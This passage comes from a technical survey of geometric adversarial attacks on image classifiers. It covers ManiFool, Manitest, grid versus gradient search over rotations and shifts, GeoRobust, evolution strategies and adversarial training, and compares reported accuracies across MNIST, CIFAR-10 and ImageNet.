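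Baker and colleagues compared the four-point and matrix-entry descriptions on a photograph of a road with synthetic second views. They started their alignment program at increasing distances from the right answer, with 2,500 trials at each distance. The four-point version reached the answer more often. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because the task was alignment and the search method was different. Corner displacements were still the usual choice in homography estimation when *Decoupled Geometric Parameterization and its Application in Deep Homography Estimation* (2025) proposed replacing them with separate geometric parameters, to avoid solving the system of linear equations that turns corners into a matrix. For an attacker, solving that system takes little computation because it has only eight unknowns, and gradients can be computed through the solution like any other step.

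## ManiFool: finding the smallest warp that changes the label

With a fixed bound, each image gets a yes or a no: either some warp inside the bound fools the classifier or none does. The answer depends on a limit that a researcher picked by hand, and an image that barely survives counts the same as one that would survive a far larger warp. The alternative is to drop the bound and look for the smallest warp that changes the label. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, turned the size of that warp into a robustness score:

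$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\tau}\; \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\|x\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x_\tau) \ne k(x)$$

Here $k(x)$ is the classifier's predicted label for the image $x$, $x_\tau$ is the image after the warp $\tau$, $e$ is the warp that leaves everything in place, and $d$ measures the distance between two warps. Dividing by $\|x\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, puts bright and dark images on the same scale. The classifier's score is the average of $\Delta$ over many images, and a higher score means a more robust classifier.

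### Measuring the distance between warps

The score is useful only if the distance $d$ measures the size of a warp well. Comparing parameters doesn't work, because a 90° rotation and a 50-pixel shift have no common scale. Pixel distance doesn't work either, because it can stay the same as a shift grows. If the only white pixel in a black image moves one step along its row, two pixel values change by 1, so the $\ell_2$ distance from the original is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The distance is still 1.41 after five steps or more.

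Fawzi and Frossard therefore add up the small changes along the way. Each step of the white pixel contributes 1.41, so a five-pixel slide has a length of 7.07. In general, all the warped versions of an image form a curved surface in pixel space, with one dimension for each warp parameter, and the distance between two warps is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the surface. This is the geodesic distance. A path $\gamma(t)$ through the warp parameters has the length

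$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\| \frac{d}{dt}\, x_{\gamma(t)} \Big\|\, dt = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top J^\top J\, \gamma'(t)}\; dt$$

where $J$ has one column per parameter, holding the rate at which every pixel changes as that parameter grows. The small matrix $J^\top J$ converts degrees, pixels of shift and scale factors into a common unit, the amount of change in the picture.

The drawback is that the unit of distance depends on the image. Sliding a finely detailed image covers more distance than sliding a smooth one by the same amount, so a score of 1.5 doesn't correspond to any particular angle or shift. Engstrom and colleagues consider this measure harder to interpret than limits on rotation and translation.

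### Manitest: searching outwards on a grid

Fawzi and Frossard lay a regular grid over the warp parameters, with steps of 0.5 pixels for shifts, 9° for rotation and 0.1 for scale. They search it by fast marching, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest routes through a network. The unwarped image starts with a distance of 0 and every other grid point with infinity. The program takes the unvisited point with the smallest distance, warps the image accordingly and checks the label. It stops if the label has changed; otherwise it updates the distances of the neighbouring points and repeats the step with the next closest unvisited point. Fast marching also estimates routes that cut across the grid cells, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm follows only the links between grid points and so overestimates the length of slanting routes.

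Since the program visits points in order of distance, the first one that fools the classifier should be the nearest one on the grid. A nearer warp may lie between grid points, because the program tries rotations only in steps of 9°. Each step moves the corner of a 28-pixel image by about 3.1 pixels, six times the shift step. The distances are also estimates. Fast marching is guaranteed to approach the true distance as the grid gets finer only if equal steps in all directions change the picture by similar amounts. Fawzi and Frossard used warps that don't meet this condition, but they found the estimates accurate in practice.

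The larger problem is how quickly the amount of computation grows with the number of parameters. A grid with 11 values per parameter has 121 points for two parameters, 14,641 for four, about 1.8 million for the six of an affine warp and 214 million for the eight of a perspective warp. Manitest visits only the points closer to the original image than the smallest warp that changes the label, but their number grows in the same way. Fawzi and Frossard's experiments use at most four parameters: two shifts, a rotation and a uniform scaling.

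Even so, they found that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in their robustness to warps. On MNIST, a convolutional network (one built from small filters that slide over the image) and a classifier with hand-designed filters had nearly equal error rates, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their robustness scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network cut the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the robustness score a lot. For images with average or lower scores, the smallest warp that fooled the classifier was hardly visible. These networks were tiny by later standards, and Manitest was too slow for much larger ones.

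### One step of ManiFool

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool. The algorithm still uses geodesic distance, but it follows the gradient towards the nearest point where the label changes instead of searching a grid.

Suppose the network labels a picture "horse" and the search is aiming for "dog". The quantity to reduce is the gap between the two scores, $g = f_{\text{horse}} - f_{\text{dog}}$, which is positive at the start. Backpropagation yields $\nabla g$, the effect of each pixel value on the gap. Subtracting a multiple of it from the image would be an ordinary pixel perturbation, which usually leaves the surface of warped images. ManiFool therefore looks for the small warp whose effect on the pixels comes closest to $-\nabla g$. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

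$$u = -J^{+}\nabla g = -(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla g$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. Geometrically, the formula projects the gradient onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface at the current image.

The factor $J^\top \nabla g$ holds the ordinary slopes of the gap, one for each warp parameter. The factor $(J^\top J)^{-1}$ makes the step independent of the parameters' units, as in the Gauss-Newton method. Suppose one unit of shift changes the picture by 2, one unit of rotation changes it by 10, and the two changes are at right angles in pixel space. If the gap falls by 2 per unit of shift and by 10 per unit of rotation, a sign step moves both parameters equally, so rotation accounts for most of the change in the picture. ManiFool divides the slopes by $2^2$ and $10^2$ to get 0.5 and 0.1, each of which changes the picture by 1.

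The length of the step comes from a line search. Kanbak (2017), in *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations*, a master's thesis with an earlier version of the algorithm, tries a range of lengths in one batch and keeps the one that brings the gap closest to zero. The later version also adds momentum, a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous step, to make it less likely that the search gets stuck:

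$$u^{(i)} = -\lambda_i \frac{J^{+}\nabla g}{\|J^{+}\nabla g\|} + \gamma\, u^{(i-1)}$$

This vector is a direction in the tangent space, and following it in a straight line would leave the curved surface. To get back, ManiFool turns the vector into a matrix and takes the matrix exponential:

$$\tau_i = \exp\Big(\sum_j u_j G_j\Big), \qquad \exp(X) = I + X + \tfrac{1}{2}X^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}X^3 + \dots$$

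Each generator $G_j$ is a fixed 3×3 matrix that describes one kind of infinitesimal change. The generator of a horizontal shift has a single 1 in the top right corner, and the generator of a rotation has −1 and 1 off the diagonal of its upper left 2×2 block. ManiFool applies $\tau_i$ to the current image and checks the label. If the label is still "horse", the next step starts from the new image. The final warp is the composition of all the steps, $\hat\tau = \tau_0 \circ \tau_1 \circ \tau_2 \circ \dots$, or in matrix form their product. Kanbak recommends computing every new image from the original with the accumulated warp, so that blur doesn't build up.

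### Why the exponential is safer than adding and clipping

An attack that adds increments to matrix entries can leave the family of warps it is meant to search. For example, adding 0.5 to one off-diagonal entry of the identity matrix and subtracting 0.5 from the other rotates the image but also changes its scale. The resulting matrix is $I + X$, where $X$ contains the increments. These are the first two terms of the exponential series for a rotation by 0.5 radians, and the full series gives an exact rotation by 28.6° with no change of scale. Clipping can also change the scale. If the coefficient bound is 0.5, clipping the matrix of a 40° rotation reduces the size of its off-diagonal entries from 0.64 to 0.5 and leaves the diagonal at 0.77. The clipped matrix rotates the image by 33° and changes its scale by 9%.

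The exponential of a combination of generators always belongs to the family that the generators describe. Composition stays inside the family too, because two rotations in a row make a rotation and two affine warps in a row make an affine warp. (Families with this property, smoothly varying parameters and an inverse for every warp are called Lie groups.) The exponential also rules out the collapsed and mirrored pictures that a wide coefficient box contains, because

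$$\det \exp(X) = e^{\operatorname{tr} X} > 0$$

for every matrix $X$, where $\operatorname{tr} X$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. A product of matrices with positive determinants has a positive determinant as well. However many steps ManiFool takes, the matrix can't flatten the image to a line or flip it.

An invertible matrix can still produce a useless warp. Kanbak and colleagues mention in their supplementary material that such a matrix can magnify an image until it is a single colour. Perspective warps can also fail in another way. The generator $X$ for the bottom-row entry $g$ squares to zero, so its exponential is $I + X$, and a step of 1.5 sets $g$ to 1.5. The resulting matrix has determinant 1, but the denominator $1 + 1.5x$ reaches zero inside the frame.

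A fixed bound also doesn't suit this scheme, because rotations of at most 30° don't form a group. Two 20° rotations combine into a 40° rotation. ManiFool depends on finding a small warp that changes the label before it reaches an absurdly large one, but the algorithm doesn't enforce this.

### Several targets and a shortcut for the distance

Because the nearest wrong label is not known in advance, ManiFool repeats the search for several target labels, usually those with the highest scores after the predicted one. Each run ends as soon as the label changes, even if the new label isn't the target. ManiFool then returns whichever of the resulting warps has the smallest geodesic distance from the unwarped image.

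Computing that distance by fast marching would again require exponential computation. Kanbak and colleagues instead assume that the direct path is the shortest. They take the matrix logarithm of the final warp, scale it up from zero in small steps, and add up the pixel distances between successive images. They checked this shortcut on 200 MNIST images with three random shifts each. The results had a correlation of 0.9988 with the fast-marching distances and were on average 0.11 lower, against a mean of 2.52. The check covered only shifts. For other warps, the direct path may be longer than the shortest one, because the matrix exponential doesn't in general follow shortest paths on the surface.

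### How close ManiFool comes to the smallest warp

Engstrom and colleagues doubt that ManiFool finds warps near the true minimum. ManiFool is a first-order method, and in their experiments the loss for rotations and shifts had many local maxima and flat regions where a gradient search can stop early. On MNIST, their own gradient attack left a standard model with 80% accuracy, while a grid search within the same limits reduced accuracy to 26%.

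The most direct test available is Kanbak and colleagues' comparison of ManiFool with Manitest on 1,000 MNIST images. The classifier was a two-layer convolutional network, and both methods used the direct-path distance. A lower score means the method found smaller warps that fooled the classifier.

| Warps | Parameters | ManiFool score | Time per image | Manitest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
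| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shifts | 3 | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 3 | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts | 4 | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's warps are 9% larger than Manitest's for shifts alone, 5% larger for rotation plus shifts, and only 1% larger with all four parameters, where ManiFool is also more than nine times as fast. So on this network its average result is close to what an exhaustive grid search finds, and the objection looks overstated.

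However, these percentages are lower limits on how far ManiFool's warps exceed the true minimum, because Manitest searches only a grid and a smaller warp may lie between grid points. Kanbak reports cases in which ManiFool found a smaller warp than Manitest for this reason. Such cases bring the two averages closer together and can hide others in which ManiFool did much worse. The grid may therefore partly explain why the two methods nearly tie with four parameters.

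The thesis also reports results for an earlier ManiFool, which had no momentum and aimed at every step for whichever label seemed nearest, so it could swing back and forth between two targets. It fooled the network on only 60.7% of MNIST images with shifts, 92.6% with rotation and shifts, 96% with four parameters, and 99.1% with affine warps, which suggests that extra parameters offer ways around a local minimum. Another algorithm in the thesis, which alternates between a pixel perturbation and the warp that best imitates it, found fooling shifts for 99.9% of the images, so the early ManiFool missed many that existed. Engstrom and colleagues describe this failure. When the early ManiFool did succeed, its warps were 19% larger than Manitest's for shifts and 25% larger for four parameters. Kanbak and colleagues report no success rates for the improved version, so it is unclear how much of the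 problem momentum and separate targets solved.

A small excess in the score can also occur alongside a large gap in accuracy under attack. Suppose the smallest fooling warp for an image has a score of 1.50 and the gradient search finds one of 1.65. The score is only 10% too high, but if the bound is 1.60, the search fails and the image counts as robust. If many images lie near the bound, a search whose scores are only slightly too high on average can miss a large share of the successful attacks. The two groups' MNIST results therefore don't contradict each other, although their networks and search procedures also differed.

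This evidence covers only handwritten digits, a two-layer network and warps with at most four parameters. Kanbak did not run Manitest on affine or perspective warps because it would have taken too long, so nobody had a reference value to compare ManiFool against in the cases where it is most useful.

### Ranking ImageNet networks

ManiFool was fast enough for Kanbak and colleagues to test networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 5,000 images to test AlexNet, three depths of VGG and three depths of ResNet. Some fooling warps were too small to see. In one example, AlexNet recognised a sorrel horse but labelled an almost identical warped copy of the picture as a basset hound.

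Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks had higher scores. Across families, neither depth nor parameter count determined the order. ResNet-18 scored lower than VGG-16 although it has more layers, and VGG-16 scored lower than ResNet-50 although it has more parameters. The order changed somewhat when Kanbak and colleagues measured how often random warps of a given distance changed the label, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 doing better relative to the VGG networks. Without a grid search to check it, the ranking by smallest warp is valid only if ManiFool overshoots by a similar amount on every network. If gradient searches get stuck more often on one design's loss surface, that design will look more robust than it is.

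*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this assumption. It returns to fixed limits on rotation, shift and scaling and looks for the worst combination without gradients. Its program, GeoRobust, repeatedly cuts the box of allowed parameters into thirds, queries the network at the centre of each piece and subdivides the pieces that could still contain a worse warp. If the network's output can't change arbitrarily fast, GeoRobust provably converges to the worst warp in the box, given enough queries. On a ResNet-50 it took a few seconds per image. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), robustness rose with the number of parameters, and extra depth helped more than extra width. The benefit of depth therefore also appears under a much more reliable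 search. The link with size is a trend across many models, so individual models such as VGG-16 can be exceptions.

### Training on the smallest fooling warps

Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool's output as training data. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which had a score of 1.13 for affine warps, and trained it further on images that ManiFool had warped. One pass through these images raised the score to 1.78, compared with 1.55 for a pass with random warps of a typical ManiFool size and 1.10 for a pass with the unwarped images. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from training on warps of that size, even random ones, and the rest from choosing the warps with ManiFool. The full five passes lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.6%.

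ManiFool produced both the training images and the scores, which is a weakness of this experiment. Training may have made small fooling warps harder for ManiFool to find without removing them. Random warps provide a partly independent check, and the network's error rate fell on those too, by more than 20% at a distance of 2.5. Engstrom and colleagues judge ManiFool training less effective than their own training on the worst of ten random warps, and they attribute this to the limits of gradient search. But they measured accuracy under a grid search and trained from scratch, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with ManiFool's.

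Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to medical images in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*. They stopped each warp just before the label changed, added the warped images to the training set in equal numbers and trained new networks from ImageNet weights. A ResNet-18 trained this way to classify photographs of skin lesions was 81% accurate on ordinary test images, 79% under random affine warps and 63% under random perspective warps, compared with 79%, 70% and 48% with conventional augmentation. The conventional augmentation used only rotations and horizontal flips, so some of the advantage may come simply from training on affine warps, not from using ManiFool to select them.

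## Rotations and translations: gradient search against grid search

Engstrom and colleagues doubted ManiFool because of their results with a much smaller family of warps, with one rotation angle and two shifts. With only three parameters, an attacker can try a dense grid of combinations and check how close a gradient search comes to the most damaging one. Engstrom and colleagues released the work in 2017 and published it at a conference in 2019, and later papers on geometric attacks still start from its result.

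### Three searches of the same box

The attacker may rotate the image by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by up to about 10% of its size along each axis. The shift limit is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. The gradient attack starts from one random warp within these limits and takes 200 PGD steps on the angle and the two shifts. Worst-of-10 draws ten random warps and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Grid search tries 5 values for each shift and 31 for the angle, or 775 warps in all. On the small images, the grid uses shifts of 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels in each direction and angles 2° apart. Worst-of-10 and grid search need only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

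The targets were a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets for the other two datasets, all standard models at the time. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random warp | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Gradient search | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid search | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

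On CIFAR-10, the gradient search failed on about 60% of the test images even though the grid contained a warp that fools the network. A lack of computation doesn't explain these failures. Each gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass, so 200 steps take roughly as much computation as 400 forward passes, compared with 10 for worst-of-10 and 775 for the grid.

Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts, and combining the two lowered it further. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.80% under a grid of shifts alone and 70.98% under a grid of rotations alone. At most 39% of the images were therefore misclassified under one grid or the other, but 74% were misclassified under the full grid, which combines shifts and rotations. This means the classifier was correct on at least 35% of the test images under every shift alone and every rotation alone on the grid, but wrong under some combination of them.

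Even grid search misses fooling warps that lie between its grid points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) refined the grid from 775 to 7,500 warps, which lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points on three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist rotations and shifts. The ImageNet grid may miss more, since its shifts are 12 pixels apart.

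### How much the single start matters

The gradient attack had only one random start, while worst-of-10 had ten random draws. If the gradient search also had ten random starts and kept the worst warp found at any step, including the starts, it would do at least as well as worst-of-10, apart from luck in the draws. It would leave no more than about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet. The gap between the two attacks in the table therefore doesn't prove that gradients are useless.

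A better test is to compare the gradient search with a single random warp, its starting point. On MNIST, the 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy from 94.23% to 79.84%. They had almost no benefit on the two photographic datasets, where accuracy was slightly higher than under one random warp on CIFAR-10 and only 0.27 points lower on ImageNet. Restarts would still help on these datasets, but mostly because each one tries a new random warp.

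The same attack lowered the accuracy of another CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained on pixel perturbations, from 58.33% under one random warp to 33.24%. This is evidence against a faulty program, and it shows that the search can make progress on photographs when the loss has a suitable shape. Training on pixel perturbations may smooth the loss, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. This is at best part of the explanation, because on MNIST the gradient search lowered accuracy less for the pixel-trained network (from 88.02% to 81.23%) than for the standard one.

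The random draws also show that vulnerability varies widely between images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 60.93% under one random warp and 20.13% under the worst of ten. If every image were equally likely to fail, ten independent draws would leave $0.6093^{10}$, or about 0.7%. On ImageNet the actual figure is 47.83%, while the same calculation gives 1%. Some images fail under a large share of the allowed warps and others under very few or none. The images with few fooling warps need a better search than random guessing.

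*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for gradient search with restarts. Its experiments combined rotation with changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Five random starts with ten gradient steps for each parameter fooled the classifier on more images than a grid search over all five parameters, and took much less computation. However, four of those parameters alter colours and leave every pixel in place, so the loss probably changes more smoothly with them than with rotation. A grid over five parameters also has to be coarse, because each parameter multiplies the number of combinations.

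Two details of their attack are useful for any gradient search over warps. Adjusting the parameters one after another generally worked better than adjusting them all at once. The attack also stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, and without this rule its success rate fell by about 2%. A search can evidently reach a warp that fools the classifier and then move away from it, so it should keep the worst input it has found, not just the last.

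*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) gives the most recent comparison, using attacks on a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. The gradient search was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It did no better than random search when the rotation angle was the only parameter, and worse when image contrast was added as a second. GeoRobust, which searches without gradients, caused the most failures at every angle limit from 2° to 30°.

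This task differs from classification and adds another obstacle to gradient search. When the system no longer detects the runway, Theau and Ducoffe record a fixed error of 5,000 metres. The gradient of a fixed value is zero, so it can't guide the search towards such a failure or onward from one. Some of APGD's trouble may come from this rule rather than from the geometry of rotation.

### Why three parameters can be harder than thousands

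Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few images against the rotation angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many low local maxima, so gradient search often stops at a warped image that the network still classifies correctly. The MNIST surfaces have fewer maxima but large flat areas, where the slope is too small to guide the search.

In a test on 50 random images, the rotation angles that fooled an ImageNet network formed separate ranges with safe angles in between. A network might misclassify a picture at 6°, classify it correctly at 10° and misclassify it again at 16°. A gradient search moves toward higher loss, so if it starts at 10°, it may miss both failures because the loss drops before it rises in either direction.

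This contrasts with pixel perturbations, for which Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reaches nearly the same loss from every start, although it adjusts hundreds or thousands of numbers. Part of the reason is that a typical limit lets each pixel value change by only a few percent of its range, so the slopes of the loss at the start stay fairly accurate throughout. A rotation from −30° to 30° moves the corner of a 32-pixel image along an arc of 24 pixels, and the corner of a 299-pixel image along one of about 220 pixels. The slopes of the blended pixel values change many times along the way, so the loss can rise and fall many times.

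The step size makes this worse on large images. A step that moves the corner of a 32-pixel image by a quarter of a pixel moves the corner of a 299-pixel image by 2.2 pixels, past the pixels used to compute the gradient. This may be one reason the gradient search made no progress on ImageNet.

Gradient search is also less likely to get trapped at a local maximum when the attack has more parameters, because the loss must fall in every direction from such a point. An attacker with three parameters has three independent directions to try, while one who can change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. As a crude model, suppose that at a point with zero slope the loss curves downwards along each independent direction with probability one half. The point is then a maximum with probability $1/2^3 = 1/8$ for three parameters, but only $1/2^{3072}$ for the colour values. Real losses aren't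 this random, but the higher success rates that Kanbak found for the early ManiFool with more parameters are consistent with this model.

Having few parameters also helps the attacker by making exhaustive search practical. A grid with only two settings for each of an image's 3,072 colour values would contain $2^{3072}$ images, while 775 combinations of a rotation and two shifts are enough to expose most of the weakness. The poor results of gradient search therefore reflect a limit of the search method, not weakness in the warps themselves.

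### Cropping, black wedges and blur

A rotated photograph loses its corners, so a network might fail only because part of the object has left the frame. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that no warp could cut anything off, and trained networks on these padded images. Grid search still lowered accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet. The 15.38% on ImageNet is about half the 31.42% measured with cropping.

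Cropping is therefore not the cause. It's less clear why the canvas made the ImageNet network more vulnerable, particularly to shifts. Shifts alone left 28.03% accuracy with the canvas and 60.42% without it. On the canvas, the photograph's sharp border stays in view and moves with every warp, which may confuse the network.

The black wedges that rotation leaves at the edges of an image could also explain the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture. Grid search reduced a standard model's accuracy to 5.37% with mirrored borders and 8.08% with black ones, so the attack doesn't depend on black wedges.

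Padding matters more once a network has trained on warped images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random warps with black padding had a grid accuracy of 59.87% when the attack used black padding, but only 40.55% when it used mirrored borders. A network trained with mirrored borders scored 53.95% against mirrored borders and 41.46% against black ones. Alternating between the two in training gave 52.60% and 56.95%. Networks evidently learn to handle the type of border they trained on as well as rotation, so a defender who tests with the same padding will overestimate the protection.

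Neither control removes the blur from bilinear blending, which affects the 1.5-pixel shifts and almost every rotation.

### Training on warped images

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with worst-of-10 adversarial training, which draws ten random warps of each training image, runs the network on all of them and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, where normal training takes one of each, so training takes about six times as long. Using the full grid would make it take hundreds of times as long.

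| Training | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 | 75.96 |
| Random warps | 95.79 | 58.90 | 32.90 | 65.96 |
| Worst of 10 random warps | 97.32 | 69.17 | 52.76 | 76.14 |

Training on random warps nearly solves the problem on MNIST and helps a lot on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raises grid accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. Worst-of-10 training does far better on ImageNet, with a grid accuracy of 52.76% and no loss on unaltered images. Drawing the training warps from a wider range, up to 40° and 13% of the image size, raises accuracy by another two points on CIFAR-10 but lowers it by two and a half on ImageNet.

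The ImageNet network trained on random warps also shows that testing a defence with gradients alone can overstate its robustness. Its accuracy under the gradient attack was 66.05%, slightly above its accuracy on unaltered images, but grid search reduced it to 32.90%.

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations does little to protect classifiers against geometric warps. It raised accuracy under grid search on CIFAR-10 only from 2.80% to 6.02%, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. Wang and colleagues found a similarly small benefit on ImageNet, where an adversarially trained Inception v3 kept 30.6% accuracy under GeoRobust's worst warps, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version.

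Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-10 training by adding a loss penalty that grows with the difference between the network's predictions for the original and warped images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised grid accuracy from 71.17% to 77.47% with the same ten random warps per image. A network designed to treat an image the same way after a quarter turn or reflection reached only 16.85% with ordinary training, and 71.64% with random rotations added to training.

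They also confirmed that gradient search is a weak attack but found, surprisingly, that it works well in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on warps chosen by gradient search kept 89.87% accuracy under a gradient attack and 69.74% under a grid search. The grid-search accuracy was close to that from worst-of-10 training and well above the 58.29% from training on purely random warps. With the penalty added, training on gradient-chosen warps gave the highest grid-search accuracy, 78.93%.

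In training, the gradient search took five steps from a random warp, with step sizes of 0.3° and 0.03 pixels. If each step has that length, the warp moves by at most 1.5° and 0.15 pixels, so the network trained on nearly random warps, each made slightly harder. Training can apparently be useful without finding the worst warp in the allowed range, but an attack that misses it makes the network look more robust than it is.

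Yang and colleagues also prove that robustness to warps need not reduce ordinary accuracy. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a label that doesn't depend on which warped version of an image the network sees. Under these assumptions, a classifier that gives the same output for all versions can minimise both the ordinary and the worst-case loss. The roughly unchanged ImageNet accuracy after worst-of-10 training is consistent with this result, but the ten-point drop in accuracy after training on random warps shows that real networks don't always achieve it.

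### Voting over random warps

Engstrom and colleagues also propose a defence that leaves the network unchanged. It classifies several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and returns the most common label. If the warps that fool the network are scattered among harmless ones, most of the votes should come from harmless ones.

On ImageNet, voting raised a standard model's grid accuracy from 31.42% to 40.21% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by almost three points. Combining voting with worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy to 56.45%. On the smaller datasets, the best results for the combination, with training warps from the wider range, were 98.47% on MNIST and 81.52% on CIFAR-10.

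Voting works best on a network that already copes with most warps, and it can make other networks less accurate. It lowered the standard MNIST model's accuracy under grid search from 26.02% to 18.80%. When the attacker has already turned a digit by 30°, the extra rotation from voting can bring it to 45°, far from anything in that model's training data. Voting also lowered the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.62% to 80.37%, because that model handles even random warps badly.

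### Evolution strategies

If gradients mislead and the grid grows too large to search, an attacker can use the results of earlier guesses to choose later ones, without computing gradients. An evolution strategy, for example, makes random changes to its best guess so far and keeps the changes that help. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) used random search and an evolutionary search to find damaging image transformations. Barbany Mayor used evolution strategies for affine warps, mainly to generate training images.

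The simpler of the two versions, called (1+1)-ES, has one current guess and one new candidate at a time. It rescales every parameter to run from −1 to 1, with the unwarped image at 0:

```
m ← 0                      # current worst warp
σ ← σ₀                     # typical size of a change
repeat:
    t ← random point from a Gaussian centred on m with width σ
        (draw again if t is outside the box)
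    if the classifier does at least as badly on t as on m:
        m ← t
        σ ← 1.5 · σ
    else:
        σ ← σ / 1.5^(1/4)
    if σ ≤ 0.6 · σ₀:
        σ ← σ₀
return m
```

Each success multiplies the width by 1.5, and every four failures divide it by 1.5, so the width stays level when one candidate in five is an improvement. When improvements are more frequent, the width grows and the search moves farther from the current guess. When they are rarer, the width shrinks and the search stays closer. The last rule resets the width after about five failures in a row, because otherwise it tends to shrink to zero around a local maximum.

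During training, the program stores $m$ and $\sigma$ for each image and resumes the search when the image comes round again, about 21 times in all. An attack on a finished network has no such history. Barbany Mayor tested this attack on an MNIST network with rotations and shifts only. Ten iterations left a standard model with 37.61% accuracy, while worst-of-10 left 27.19% and grid search 0.00%. (The network differs from the MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues, which kept 26% under grid search.)

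Barbany Mayor suggests that the result is poor because the history is missing and because a Gaussian produces few candidates near the edges of the box, where the worst warps usually lie. Neither reason explains why 100 iterations did no better than 10, leaving 37.87% accuracy. With the starting width used for attacks, $\sigma_0 = 0.75$, the restart rule keeps the typical change above about 14° of rotation and 1.4 pixels of shift. A hundred candidates this widely spread should fool many more images than ten random warps do. A fault in the program is therefore a more likely explanation than a limit of evolution strategies.

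Training with (1+1)-ES at 50 iterations per image gave a grid accuracy of 90.08%, compared with 87.16% for worst-of-10 training, but took about five times as long. With 10 or 20 iterations, it had no advantage.

### From three parameters to six

Barbany Mayor then added shear and two scale factors to cover the full affine family. A grid with 31 values for each of the two angles and 5 for each of the other four parameters would contain 600,625 warps per image, so these tests used only random draws.

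| Training on MNIST | No attack | Worst-of-10 | Worst-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.91 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Worst of 10 random warps | 97.05 | 75.91 | 39.58 |
| (1+1)-ES, two of three runs | 98.04 | 71.41 | 33.16 |
| (1+1)-ES, third run | 80.8 | 19.3 | 6.1 |

(The third run's figures follow from the published averages.)

Ten random warps cut the standard model's accuracy to 27.19% when they used rotations and shifts, and to 0.16% when they used all six parameters. The extra parameters clearly make the attack much stronger, although some combinations may make a digit hard for even a person to read. After worst-of-10 training, accuracy still fell from 75.91% to 39.58% when the attacker drew 100 warps, and more draws would presumably lower it further. Ten random warps are a very sparse sample of a six-parameter box, in both training and testing. The evolution strategy was supposed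 to use its tries more efficiently, but it was unstable and did worse even in its two good runs.

The other version, CMA-ES, also estimates which parameters to change together. For example, a clockwise rotation might do more damage when combined with a shift to the left. CMA-ES stores these relationships in a covariance matrix $C$, which sets the shape of the distribution it draws candidates from. For six parameters, the matrix has 21 independent entries, and Barbany Mayor's program updated them twice per training step, using six candidates each time.

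Training with CMA-ES failed completely. Two variants ended at exactly 9.80% accuracy, with or without an attack. This is the share of zeros among the MNIST test images, so the networks had probably learned to answer "0" every time. Both variants rescaled the matrix after each update by

$$C \leftarrow \frac{C}{\det C}$$

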